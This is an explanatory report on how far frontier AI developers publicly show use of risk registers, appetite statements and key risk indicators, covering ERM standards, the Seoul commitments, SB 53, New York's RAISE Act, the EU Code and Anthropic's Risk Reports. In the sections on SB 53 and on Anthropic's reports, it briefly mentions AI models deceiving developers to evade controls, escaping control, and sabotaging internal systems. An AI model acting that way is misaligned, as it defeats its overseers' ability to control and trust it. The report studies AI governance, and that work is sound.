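# Do frontier AI developers use risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators? The public evidence

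## What are risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of identifying, rating, treating and reporting all of an organisation's significant risks together, under the oversight of its board. Directors need to see these risks together because a lawsuit, a data theft and a fall in sales can all reduce the same funds and damage the same reputation. Companies that practise ERM commonly use three linked tools. A risk register is a maintained list of the risks. A risk appetite statement sets out how much risk the organisation is willing to take. Key risk indicators are measurements used as warnings that a risk is growing.

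This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the evidence comes from the sixteen that had published or promised a safety framework (a policy on severe risks from their most capable models) by the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists all sixteen, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

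### ISO 31000 and the COSO framework

Much of the vocabulary comes from two bodies. One is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes ISO 31000, a set of guidelines for organisations of any size in any sector. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the 2018 edition, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers opportunities as well as threats. It describes a cycle in which an organisation decides the scope and the criteria for judging risks, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats them, monitoring and recording throughout. Under the guidelines, top management should also establish the amount and type of risk the organisation may or may not take, and assign authority and accountability for managing it.

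The other body is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five American accounting and finance associations fund. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) sets out twenty principles under five headings: governance and culture, strategy and objective-setting, performance, review and revision, and information, communication and reporting. One of the twenty is defining risk appetite, which management proposes and the board reviews, challenges and agrees to. COSO also warns that enterprise risk management is "more than a risk listing". A company could keep a flawless register and still fail at risk management if nobody used it to make decisions.

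Both documents are guidance and leave the details to the organisation. A more detailed source is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which explains ERM to cybersecurity staff who have never dealt with a corporate risk department.

### The risk register

The NIST guide *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes registers at several levels. Teams that run individual systems keep their own registers, which the organisation combines into an enterprise register. It then uses the enterprise register to prepare a risk profile for senior executives, which is a short ranked list of the most significant risks. A board member may therefore never see the full register.

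A risk register entry should describe a scenario, not just a topic such as "cyberattack". According to Quinn and colleagues, a complete scenario names the source of uncertainty, any conditions that make the event more likely, the resources affected and the expected result. The entry then needs a rating, which is usually calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact. Many organisations score each from 1 to 5, so ratings range from 1 to 25.

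Most registers give each risk two ratings. The inherent rating describes the risk before any safeguards, and the residual rating describes what remains once they are in place. The gap between them is the company's estimate of how much its safeguards reduce the risk. That estimate can be wrong because, as ISO notes, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

The invented entry below concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. On this company's scale, a likelihood of 4 means a 20 to 50% chance in a year, 2 means 1 to 5%, and 1 means less than 1%. An impact of 5 means harm the company could not reverse.

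| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and category | SEC-07, information security |
| Description | An intruder takes over a contractor's account and copies the weights of an unreleased model |
| Cause | Contractors use their own laptops, and some keep their access after the work ends |
| Consequence | Permanent loss of control over the model, misuse by others, loss of revenue |
| Inherent rating | Likelihood 4 × impact 5 = 20 |
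| Controls | Hardware login keys, caps on download volume, alerts on bulk copying |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 2 × impact 5 = 10 |
| Accepted ceiling | 8 |
| Response | Reduce further: move contractors to company-managed machines |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Status and review date | Open, above ceiling; review in 30 days |

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score, although few boards would regard them as equivalent. Whether a score of 10 is too high and 8 is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk appetite, which a register alone does not set.

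### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance applies this deliberately broad idea to a particular objective, preferably in the units that the organisation already uses to measure that objective. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should be available for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption during core hours may last longer than five minutes. Only the tolerance is precise enough that everyone would recognise a breach.

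Guidance differs on how precise a risk appetite statement should be. GARP (2025), a professional association for risk managers, recommends simple qualitative statements, one for each critical risk. Rittenberg and Martens (2012), in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, a paper commissioned by COSO, accept that some organisations manage with words like "low" and "high", but regard such statements as vague and hard to implement, and expect them to become more precise with experience. In one of their more precise examples, a lender states that losses on impaired loans should not exceed 0.25% of its loan portfolio, and expects significant remedial action if they pass 0.28%. In another, an organisation will not accept more than a 5% risk that a new line of business reduces operating earnings by more than 5% over ten years.

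The limit on the new business line combines a probability with a severity, which is the most testable form a tolerance can take. Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates developers' safety frameworks, want AI companies to set limits this way. As an illustration, they give a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation has used such limits for decades, but there the regulator sets the number. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

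Sources don't use these terms consistently. An older NIST publication uses "risk tolerance" for both risk appetite and risk tolerance, and ISO's passage on the amount and type of risk describes risk appetite without using the term. Anyone searching a company's documents therefore has to look for stated limits on acceptable risk as well as for the terms themselves.

In the example, the company's statement might read: "We have a very low appetite for losing control of model weights." The tolerance makes this testable by requiring that the chance of an outsider obtaining a complete copy stay below 1% per year. On the company's scoring scale, this limit is a maximum rating of 8. With impact fixed at 5, the only possible ratings are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so the entry complies only if likelihood falls to 1. Although its residual rating of 10 is only slightly above 8, it means the company is accepting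 a chance of theft up to five times its stated limit.

The owner therefore cannot simply note the figure and wait for the next review. There are a few ways to bring it down:

- **Cut the likelihood.** If contractors may work only on company-managed machines that cannot export the weights, likelihood might drop to 1, for a rating of 1 × 5 = 5.
- **Cut the impact.** If no single account can reach the whole set of weights, a thief gets only a fragment. An impact of 4 gives 2 × 4 = 8, exactly at the ceiling.
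- **Stop the activity.** The company can withdraw contractors' access altogether and bear the delay to its projects.

Insurance, a common answer to financial risks, would do little here. It would compensate the company and leave the weights with the thief.

If none of these can happen soon, the owner takes the matter to whoever sets the ceiling, normally the board or a committee acting for it. That body can order a halt, grant a written exception with an end date, or raise the ceiling to 10, which would make the entry comply although the danger is unchanged. Raising the ceiling is legitimate if the directors understand that they are accepting a chance of up to 5% a year. If managers raise it themselves to clear an awkward item from the register, the ceiling no longer limits anything.

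### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

A register is updated only when it is reviewed, and much can change in the months between reviews. Companies use key risk indicators (KRIs) to track risk during those months. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), another COSO paper, defines KRIs as metrics that give an early signal of increasing exposure to risk. It contrasts them with key performance indicators, which mostly describe past results. For a company that sells on credit, last quarter's unpaid bills are a performance indicator, while the published accounts of its 25 largest customers are a risk indicator because they may show which customers will struggle to pay next year.

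Beasley and colleagues suggest finding a good indicator by starting from a loss and working backwards through the events that led to it. The closer the measure is to the root cause, the more time management has to respond. A chain of buffet restaurants in their paper watches petrol prices because its customers eat out less when fuel becomes expensive, and it can promote cheaper meals before customer numbers fall. Management sets the trigger points and the resulting actions in advance. Reports to the board often reduce each indicator to green, yellow (or amber) or red.

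A key control indicator (KCI) measures whether a safeguard is working. Campos and colleagues pair it with the KRI in a rule that if the KRI reaches a given threshold, the KCI must meet a given level. That level depends on the company's risk tolerance. Once a company has fixed how much risk it accepts and how dangerous its model has become, the minimum strength of its safeguards follows. Setting any two of these three quantities therefore determines the third. Campos and colleagues hold that if the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must stop development until it can.

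Working backwards from the theft of the weights gives a chain of events: a project hires more contractors, more accounts gain access, an intruder takes over one of them, and a large download begins. A count of past thefts would come far too late. A count of unusual downloads would be better, but would leave perhaps hours to act. The company therefore chooses a KRI near the start of the chain, the number of contractor accounts with permission to read the weights. Ten is normal, amber begins at 15 and red at 25. Its KCI is the share of simulated thefts that its security team stops before the copying finishes, with a required minimum of 95%.

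When the indicator is at amber, the owner has five working days to check every account and explain the rise. Suppose a rushed project then raises the count to 27. As agreed beforehand, the owner freezes new contractor access that day, removes every account without a current need, informs the chief risk officer and rates the risk again without waiting for the scheduled review. If the extra accounts have raised the likelihood back to 3, the residual rating becomes 3 × 5 = 15, nearly twice the ceiling, and the case goes to the board's committee.

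The KCI can give the company reason to reopen the entry even while the account count stays green. If the security team stops only 80% of staged thefts, the company no longer has grounds for scoring the residual likelihood at 2. An indicator does not treat a risk, as Beasley and colleagues point out, and a badly designed one can create a false sense of security.

### What companies in other industries disclose

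Banks offer the most useful comparison, because their supervisors expect these tools. The book chapter *Risk Appetite* notes that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advises boards to approve and review an appetite and tolerance statement for operational risk. European Union law requires banks to publish a concise risk statement approved by the management body, with key figures relating the bank's risks to its tolerance. Large banks therefore describe their appetite and at least some of their limits in public reports, but they do not normally publish their registers.

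Companies outside banking also face pressure to disclose their risk appetite. Rittenberg and Martens report that regulators and investors have called on companies to explain how much risk they accept, and cite a mining company that set out its appetite for operational risks but left shareholders to judge the commodity-price risk. Before scoring a company's enterprise risk management as adequate, some credit-rating agencies expect its management to be able to state its risk appetite.

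Organisations have good reason to keep their risk registers and indicators private. Quinn and colleagues observe that they must balance informing outsiders against protecting sensitive information from competitors and adversaries. The entry for SEC-07, for example, would be useful to a thief. Even an academic study, NC State ERM Initiative's *The Art & Science of Key Risk Indicators*, identifies its five case-study companies only by sector and revenue. Governments are an exception. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points to the UK's National Risk Register, a public document that classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

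The absence of a public register is therefore weak evidence that a company has none, while the absence of a public appetite statement is stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 98% of companies with a register keep it private, and that half of those with an appetite statement publish at least a version of it. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate that each document exists should lower it to about 49% (0.98 ÷ 1.98) after finding no public register, and to about 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5) after finding no public appetite statement.

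That shift is real but well short of proof, and the comparison with banking may overstate it for companies outside banking rules. In a 2011 survey that Rittenberg and Martens cite, fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating risk appetite. UN CEB's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2019), written for United Nations agencies, say that a risk appetite statement is not essential and that an organisation may choose other ways to deal with risk-taking. A developer that publishes no risk appetite statement may still have set limits on risk in another document.

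## Which published documents could show that a developer uses them?

Public evidence of how a developer manages risk comes mainly from its safety framework and the reports it publishes with new models. Securities filings and voluntary reports to the OECD add some detail. Developers publish most of these documents because they promised governments they would or because a law requires it. A missing item therefore counts against a developer much more if the developer had a duty to publish it.

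### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company without a public safety framework was to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

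*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in the policy database AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments. The companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". They promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. They also promise to keep their internal governance under review and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

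A threshold for intolerable risk resembles a risk tolerance, since both set a limit that the company undertakes not to exceed. However, companies may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. Suppose a company chooses capabilities, and promises not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon unless strong safeguards are in place. Outsiders could test that promise, but they still would not know how many deaths, and at what probability, the company is willing to risk once the safeguards are working.

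The companies agree to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which is what a key risk indicator measures, although the commitments do not use the term. They also agree to monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate, which is what a key control indicator measures. They do not have to publish either set of measurements.

Nothing in the text requires a risk register. A company could identify, assess and manage its risks, and assign people to do so, without keeping one. A company that keeps a register may keep it private. The commitment to public transparency exempts information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should instead share that information with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

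### Which signatories have published a framework

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the same figures in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that, of the other two companies, IBM summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

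| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen therefore kept the promise to publish. These counts run only to early 2026. Stelling and colleagues mention a document from February 2026 and still list all six companies as missing, but neither count would include a framework that one of the six released later that year.

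Some of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed have since changed a good deal. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4, the fifth version that Anthropic had released that year. Newer versions may include practices that Stelling and colleagues found missing, or omit ones that they credited.

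A published framework may also lack what the company promised. In the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, with Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's lacking them. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, while Cohere's includes neither. All twelve contain something on accountability, but METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague intention can count the same as a detailed procedure.

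### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made part of this voluntary practice compulsory from 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

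Each of these companies must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, its internal governance, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

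The ten topics do not include a risk register. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it could do this by describing its methods in general terms, without listing individual scenarios, ratings or owners.

SB 53 does not require a risk appetite statement either, although its definition of catastrophic risk specifies a severity and a kind of event, as a risk tolerance would. The definition determines which risks the law covers, namely foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A risk tolerance would also limit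 the probability of such an incident, for example to less than one in 10,000 per year. SB 53 sets no such limit and does not require companies to state their own.

The closest match for a key risk indicator is the duty to define capability thresholds and assess models against them, but companies need not publish a running series of measurements. They must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, though most of these reports would come too late to serve as warnings. The theft of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the theft in SEC-07, the invented register entry, would not by itself trigger a report if nobody was harmed. One category that could give earlier warning covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially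 increased catastrophic risk.

Developers also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put this information in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that many developers already published with new models. System cards are often the best public evidence of what a company has measured, but each describes one model at the time of release, while a risk register is a continuing record that is useful partly because it shows what has changed.

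SB 53 requires one recurring risk report, but the public cannot read it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

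Even so, the law makes a published framework better evidence than it used to be. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, though they find it unclear what counts as a violation. A company's claim to keep a risk register is therefore more credible in its SB 53 framework than in a blog post. But the same liability gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove the claim, so its absence is hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

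### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. According to Anthropic's short announcement, the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging models' capabilities against these risks and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The announcement closely follows the topics in the law and doesn't mention a risk register, risk appetite statement or key risk indicators, but it would not necessarily list every procedure in the framework.

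Anthropic has designated its compliance framework as the one that meets SB 53. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Anyone studying Anthropic therefore has two frameworks to read, and their legal standing probably differs. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the duty to comply may not cover it, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still could. When Stelling and colleagues studied Anthropic, they assessed the voluntary policy because they considered it the more comprehensive of the two.

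Anthropic supports the law and argues that it prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The text partly supports this claim, since a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification need not convince outsiders, but they will know that the framework changed.

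### How SB 53 is working

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy and calls it a critical first step. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims.

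More than a year after the law passed, according to Singer and colleagues, California has yet to settle which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They expect the state will need to strengthen the system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Of the unsettled questions, the level of detail bears most directly on enterprise risk management. If officials accept general descriptions, frameworks may never show whether a company has a risk register. Companies will have to disclose much of what a register contains if officials expect names, limits and review dates.

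Critics had already argued that the law relied more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", while safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Both critiques date from the weeks around the law's start, before anyone could see it in operation. Carnegie's call to build up outside evaluation suggests that the problem remained in November.

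### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to publish anything under it. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

The rewritten text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten topics for a public framework and the same transparency reports. Like SB 53, it requires no risk register, appetite statement or set of key risk indicators. As under SB 53, developers send officials confidential summaries of risk from internal use. In New York, these go to an office within the state's Department of Financial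 Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. An official could therefore reasonably object to a New York framework that mentions internal governance without identifying who makes decisions. But the act does not define "in detail", so developers and the new office may disagree about how much is enough.

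New York is also stricter about incidents and repeat offences. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Every two years, or sooner if the facts change, large developers must file a disclosure statement listing their addresses, major owners and three contacts. The contacts receive official inquiries, so naming them does not identify who owns particular risks.

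More states may require developers to publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts in an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI this way. If those states copy California's ten topics, companies will have to publish more frameworks but won't have to disclose any more of their risk registers.

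### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer to requiring the three tools. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the potential for large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society). Developers can show that they meet those duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

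Signing the Code is optional, and companies may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

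Signatories to the Code must list the risks that could stem from a model and identify which are systemic. They then develop scenarios for each systemic risk, estimate its size and decide whether it is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), they must also assign and document responsibility for these risks at every level of the organisation, including who owns them and who provides assurance. These requirements cover most of the fields of a risk register: a description, a rating, the safeguards and an owner. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the Code into a sample policy, also has something like a review date, because its fictional developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

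A company could do all this without keeping a single company-wide register, because the Code organises the work by model. In SEC-07, for example, contractors might have access to the weights of several models. Separate assessments could each rate the danger as small while nobody counted the accounts across models. An enterprise register could reveal that problem, and would also cover business risks outside the Code.

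The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a risk appetite statement, because a company must describe and justify its "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and base its decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers that are based on model capabilities and extend at least one level beyond what the company's models have reached. The company may add risk estimates to these tiers but does not have to, so a compliant framework may lack a limit that combines probability and severity.

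The tiers can also work as limits for key risk indicators. In METR's draft example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of users who want access to its advanced hacking abilities. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the test result is a key risk indicator. To have a matching key control indicator, the draft would need a measure of how well the security works.

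The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. This estimate resembles an early-warning indicator. For example, a company that expects to cross the cyber tier in eight months but needs a year to improve its security knows it has a problem before any model fails a test.

The main reader of these documents is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models. It receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, and signatories must also report to it on their risk assessments and safeguards. EU law protects the confidentiality of what they send. METR's draft provides for public summaries of the framework and model reports only "as necessary".

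Mistral, for example, is one of the six Seoul signatories with no published framework, but by signing the Code it committed to giving the AI Office one for any model that the chapter covers. European officials could therefore have a detailed account of Mistral's risk management that is not public.

The four texts compare as follows.

| Text | Nearest to a register | Nearest to an appetite statement | Nearest to indicators | Main readers |
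|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nothing specific | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Monitoring how close a model is to a threshold | The public, except for sensitive material |
| SB 53 | Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Capability thresholds | Tests against those thresholds | The public; state officials only for the internal-use summaries |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, described "in detail" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
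| EU Code | Risk list, scenarios, estimates and assigned responsibilities | Acceptance criteria with a justification | Measurable tiers and forecasts of reaching them | The AI Office; the public may get summaries |

### A ladder of evidence

Because none of these texts requires the three tools by name, most of the evidence that a developer uses them is indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. The ranking below goes from weakest to strongest. Its examples use the indicator from SEC-07, the number of contractor accounts with permission to read model weights.

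1. The company mentions the term. Its framework refers to "key risk indicators" but never explains what they are.
2. The company promises the practice. It undertakes to monitor access to model weights and to act if access grows too wide.
3. The company describes the process. It explains that the head of security counts contractor accounts every week and freezes new access as soon as the count reaches the red limit.
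4. The company publishes the record. Outsiders can see that the count passed the limit in June and that the freeze began the same day.
5. An outsider checks it. An auditor compares the published counts with the access logs and reports whether they match.

A developer may not do what its framework promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer would normally publish them. A description of a practice can also go out of date. A 2022 Anthropic research paper described a form of open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but Stelling and colleagues would not assume that a practice described in such a paper had continued if it was missing from the current framework.

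Evidence can skip steps on the ladder. If an auditor inspected a private register and published only a conclusion, that would still be strong evidence. Sending a document to a regulator is not enough to reach the top step, because the Office of Emergency Services may receive a summary every quarter without testing whether it is accurate.

A risk appetite statement also fits the ladder a little differently, because the published statement is itself the record. It is harder to show that the developer follows it. Outsiders would need evidence of decisions, such as a delayed release or a written exception from the board.

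SaferAI's criterion scores measure the published text more finely, showing on a scale from 0 to 100% how fully a safety framework addresses each of 65 practices. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company can score well for detailed commitments it does not keep, and it gets no credit for careful work it does not publish.

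## Do frontier developers keep risk registers?

No frontier developer appears to have published a risk register, although several have published parts of one. Nvidia describes a collection of hazards, Cohere grades likelihood and severity, and Meta sets out scenarios for the catastrophes that concern it most. Anthropic comes closest with the Risk Reports it has published since February 2026, which describe a few catastrophic risks, the safeguards against each and how much risk Anthropic thinks remains. Companies in any industry normally keep their registers private, so some of these developers may well have a full one.

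### The term in public documents

The four main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) do not use the terms "risk register", "risk inventory" or "hazard log". Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. The Frontier Model Forum uses "risk registers" in a report on safety frameworks, but only to refer to the registers that governments keep of national risks. The closest wording from a developer is Nvidia's "comprehensive repository of potential hazards". Frameworks, system cards and risk reports together run to thousands of pages, so one of them may contain a passing mention.

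A company could also keep a register without mentioning it publicly. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for an "Executive Risk Council" to oversee its security programmes, in line with ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Companies that follow the standard document their security risks and identify an owner for each, so a working council would probably have something like a register to review. But Anthropic called its plans non-binding, and a plan is weaker evidence than a description of the council at work.

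### Hazards and scenarios

Nvidia's framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describes mapping the hazards in the company's repository to assets. This kind of mapping could reveal a danger that several models share, such as the contractor accounts in the invented entry SEC-07. Nvidia does not publish the repository's contents, so outsiders cannot tell which other fields of a register it has.

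Meta publishes more of the substance of a risk register. Stelling and colleagues report that it maps the causal pathways that could lead to each catastrophic outcome. A three-column table lists the outcomes, the threat scenarios and examples of the capabilities that would enable them. One outcome is an attack, automated from start to finish, that compromises a large company's network even though the company follows best practice, such as keeping its software fully patched and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

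The first two columns correspond to the consequence and cause in a register. The third lists abilities to test, which SEC-07 has no place for. If a new model lacks those abilities, Meta has some reason to think the scenario is still out of reach. But the table has no columns for likelihood, safeguards, owners or review dates, so it describes what Meta worries about without showing how large Meta thinks each danger is.

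Stelling and colleagues found concrete scenarios or causal pathways in only two of the twelve frameworks they assessed, Meta's and xAI's. They scored Meta 41% and xAI 31% for risk modelling, and the other ten between 4% and 29%.

### Ratings of likelihood and severity

Nvidia's framework has a formula for scoring risks, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Engineers use a similar product of three scores in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a design. In that method, a fault scores higher if it is harder to detect.

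Suppose a company scores all three factors from 1 to 5 in that way. A theft of model weights that sets off an alarm at once might score 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, and one that nobody would notice for months would score 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. The third factor makes sense because a company can respond only to a theft it knows about. However, multiplying the scores is still a weakness, because a frequent and well-hidden nuisance (5 × 1 × 5 = 25) would outrank an unlikely catastrophe that is slightly easier to detect (1 × 5 × 4 = 20).

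Cohere grades likelihood and severity in words, from low to very high. This avoids false precision but, as with risk appetite, the words are vague unless the company defines them.

Outsiders also learn little from a published method if the results stay private. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer publishes severity or probability scores for the risks it has modelled.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

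Anthropic does publish ratings, though in words rather than numbers. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a plan for improving its safeguards. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. This helps to catch risks that a company can miss when it assesses each model separately. The report summarises four risks.

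| Risk | How the harm could come about | Main safeguards | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Models speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or to make other AI risks grow faster | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
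| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain one | Real-time filters, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for finding weaknesses, controls against theft of weights | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A better-resourced team creates one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Monitoring of model capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

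Each risk has its own chapter. Anthropic explains how the harm could happen, which models are relevant and what they can do. It then describes the safeguards and ends with a rating of the remaining risk. Version 3.4 of the policy explicitly requires each report to analyse "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

That order resembles the move from inherent to residual risk in a risk register. Anthropic considers the risk from known weapons very low with its filters in place, but the summary has no rating for the risk without them.

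When Anthropic announced the reports, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The summary attaches no probabilities to its ratings, so a reader cannot tell how much larger a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

The chapter on sabotage does give a rough number for severity. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. If the catastrophe has probability p and would cause harm H, its expected harm is p × H. Raising the probability to 1.5p adds 0.5 × p × H, so Anthropic estimates that the sabotage would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself. This estimate helps rank sabotage against the other risks, but converting it to a probability of harm would require a value for p.

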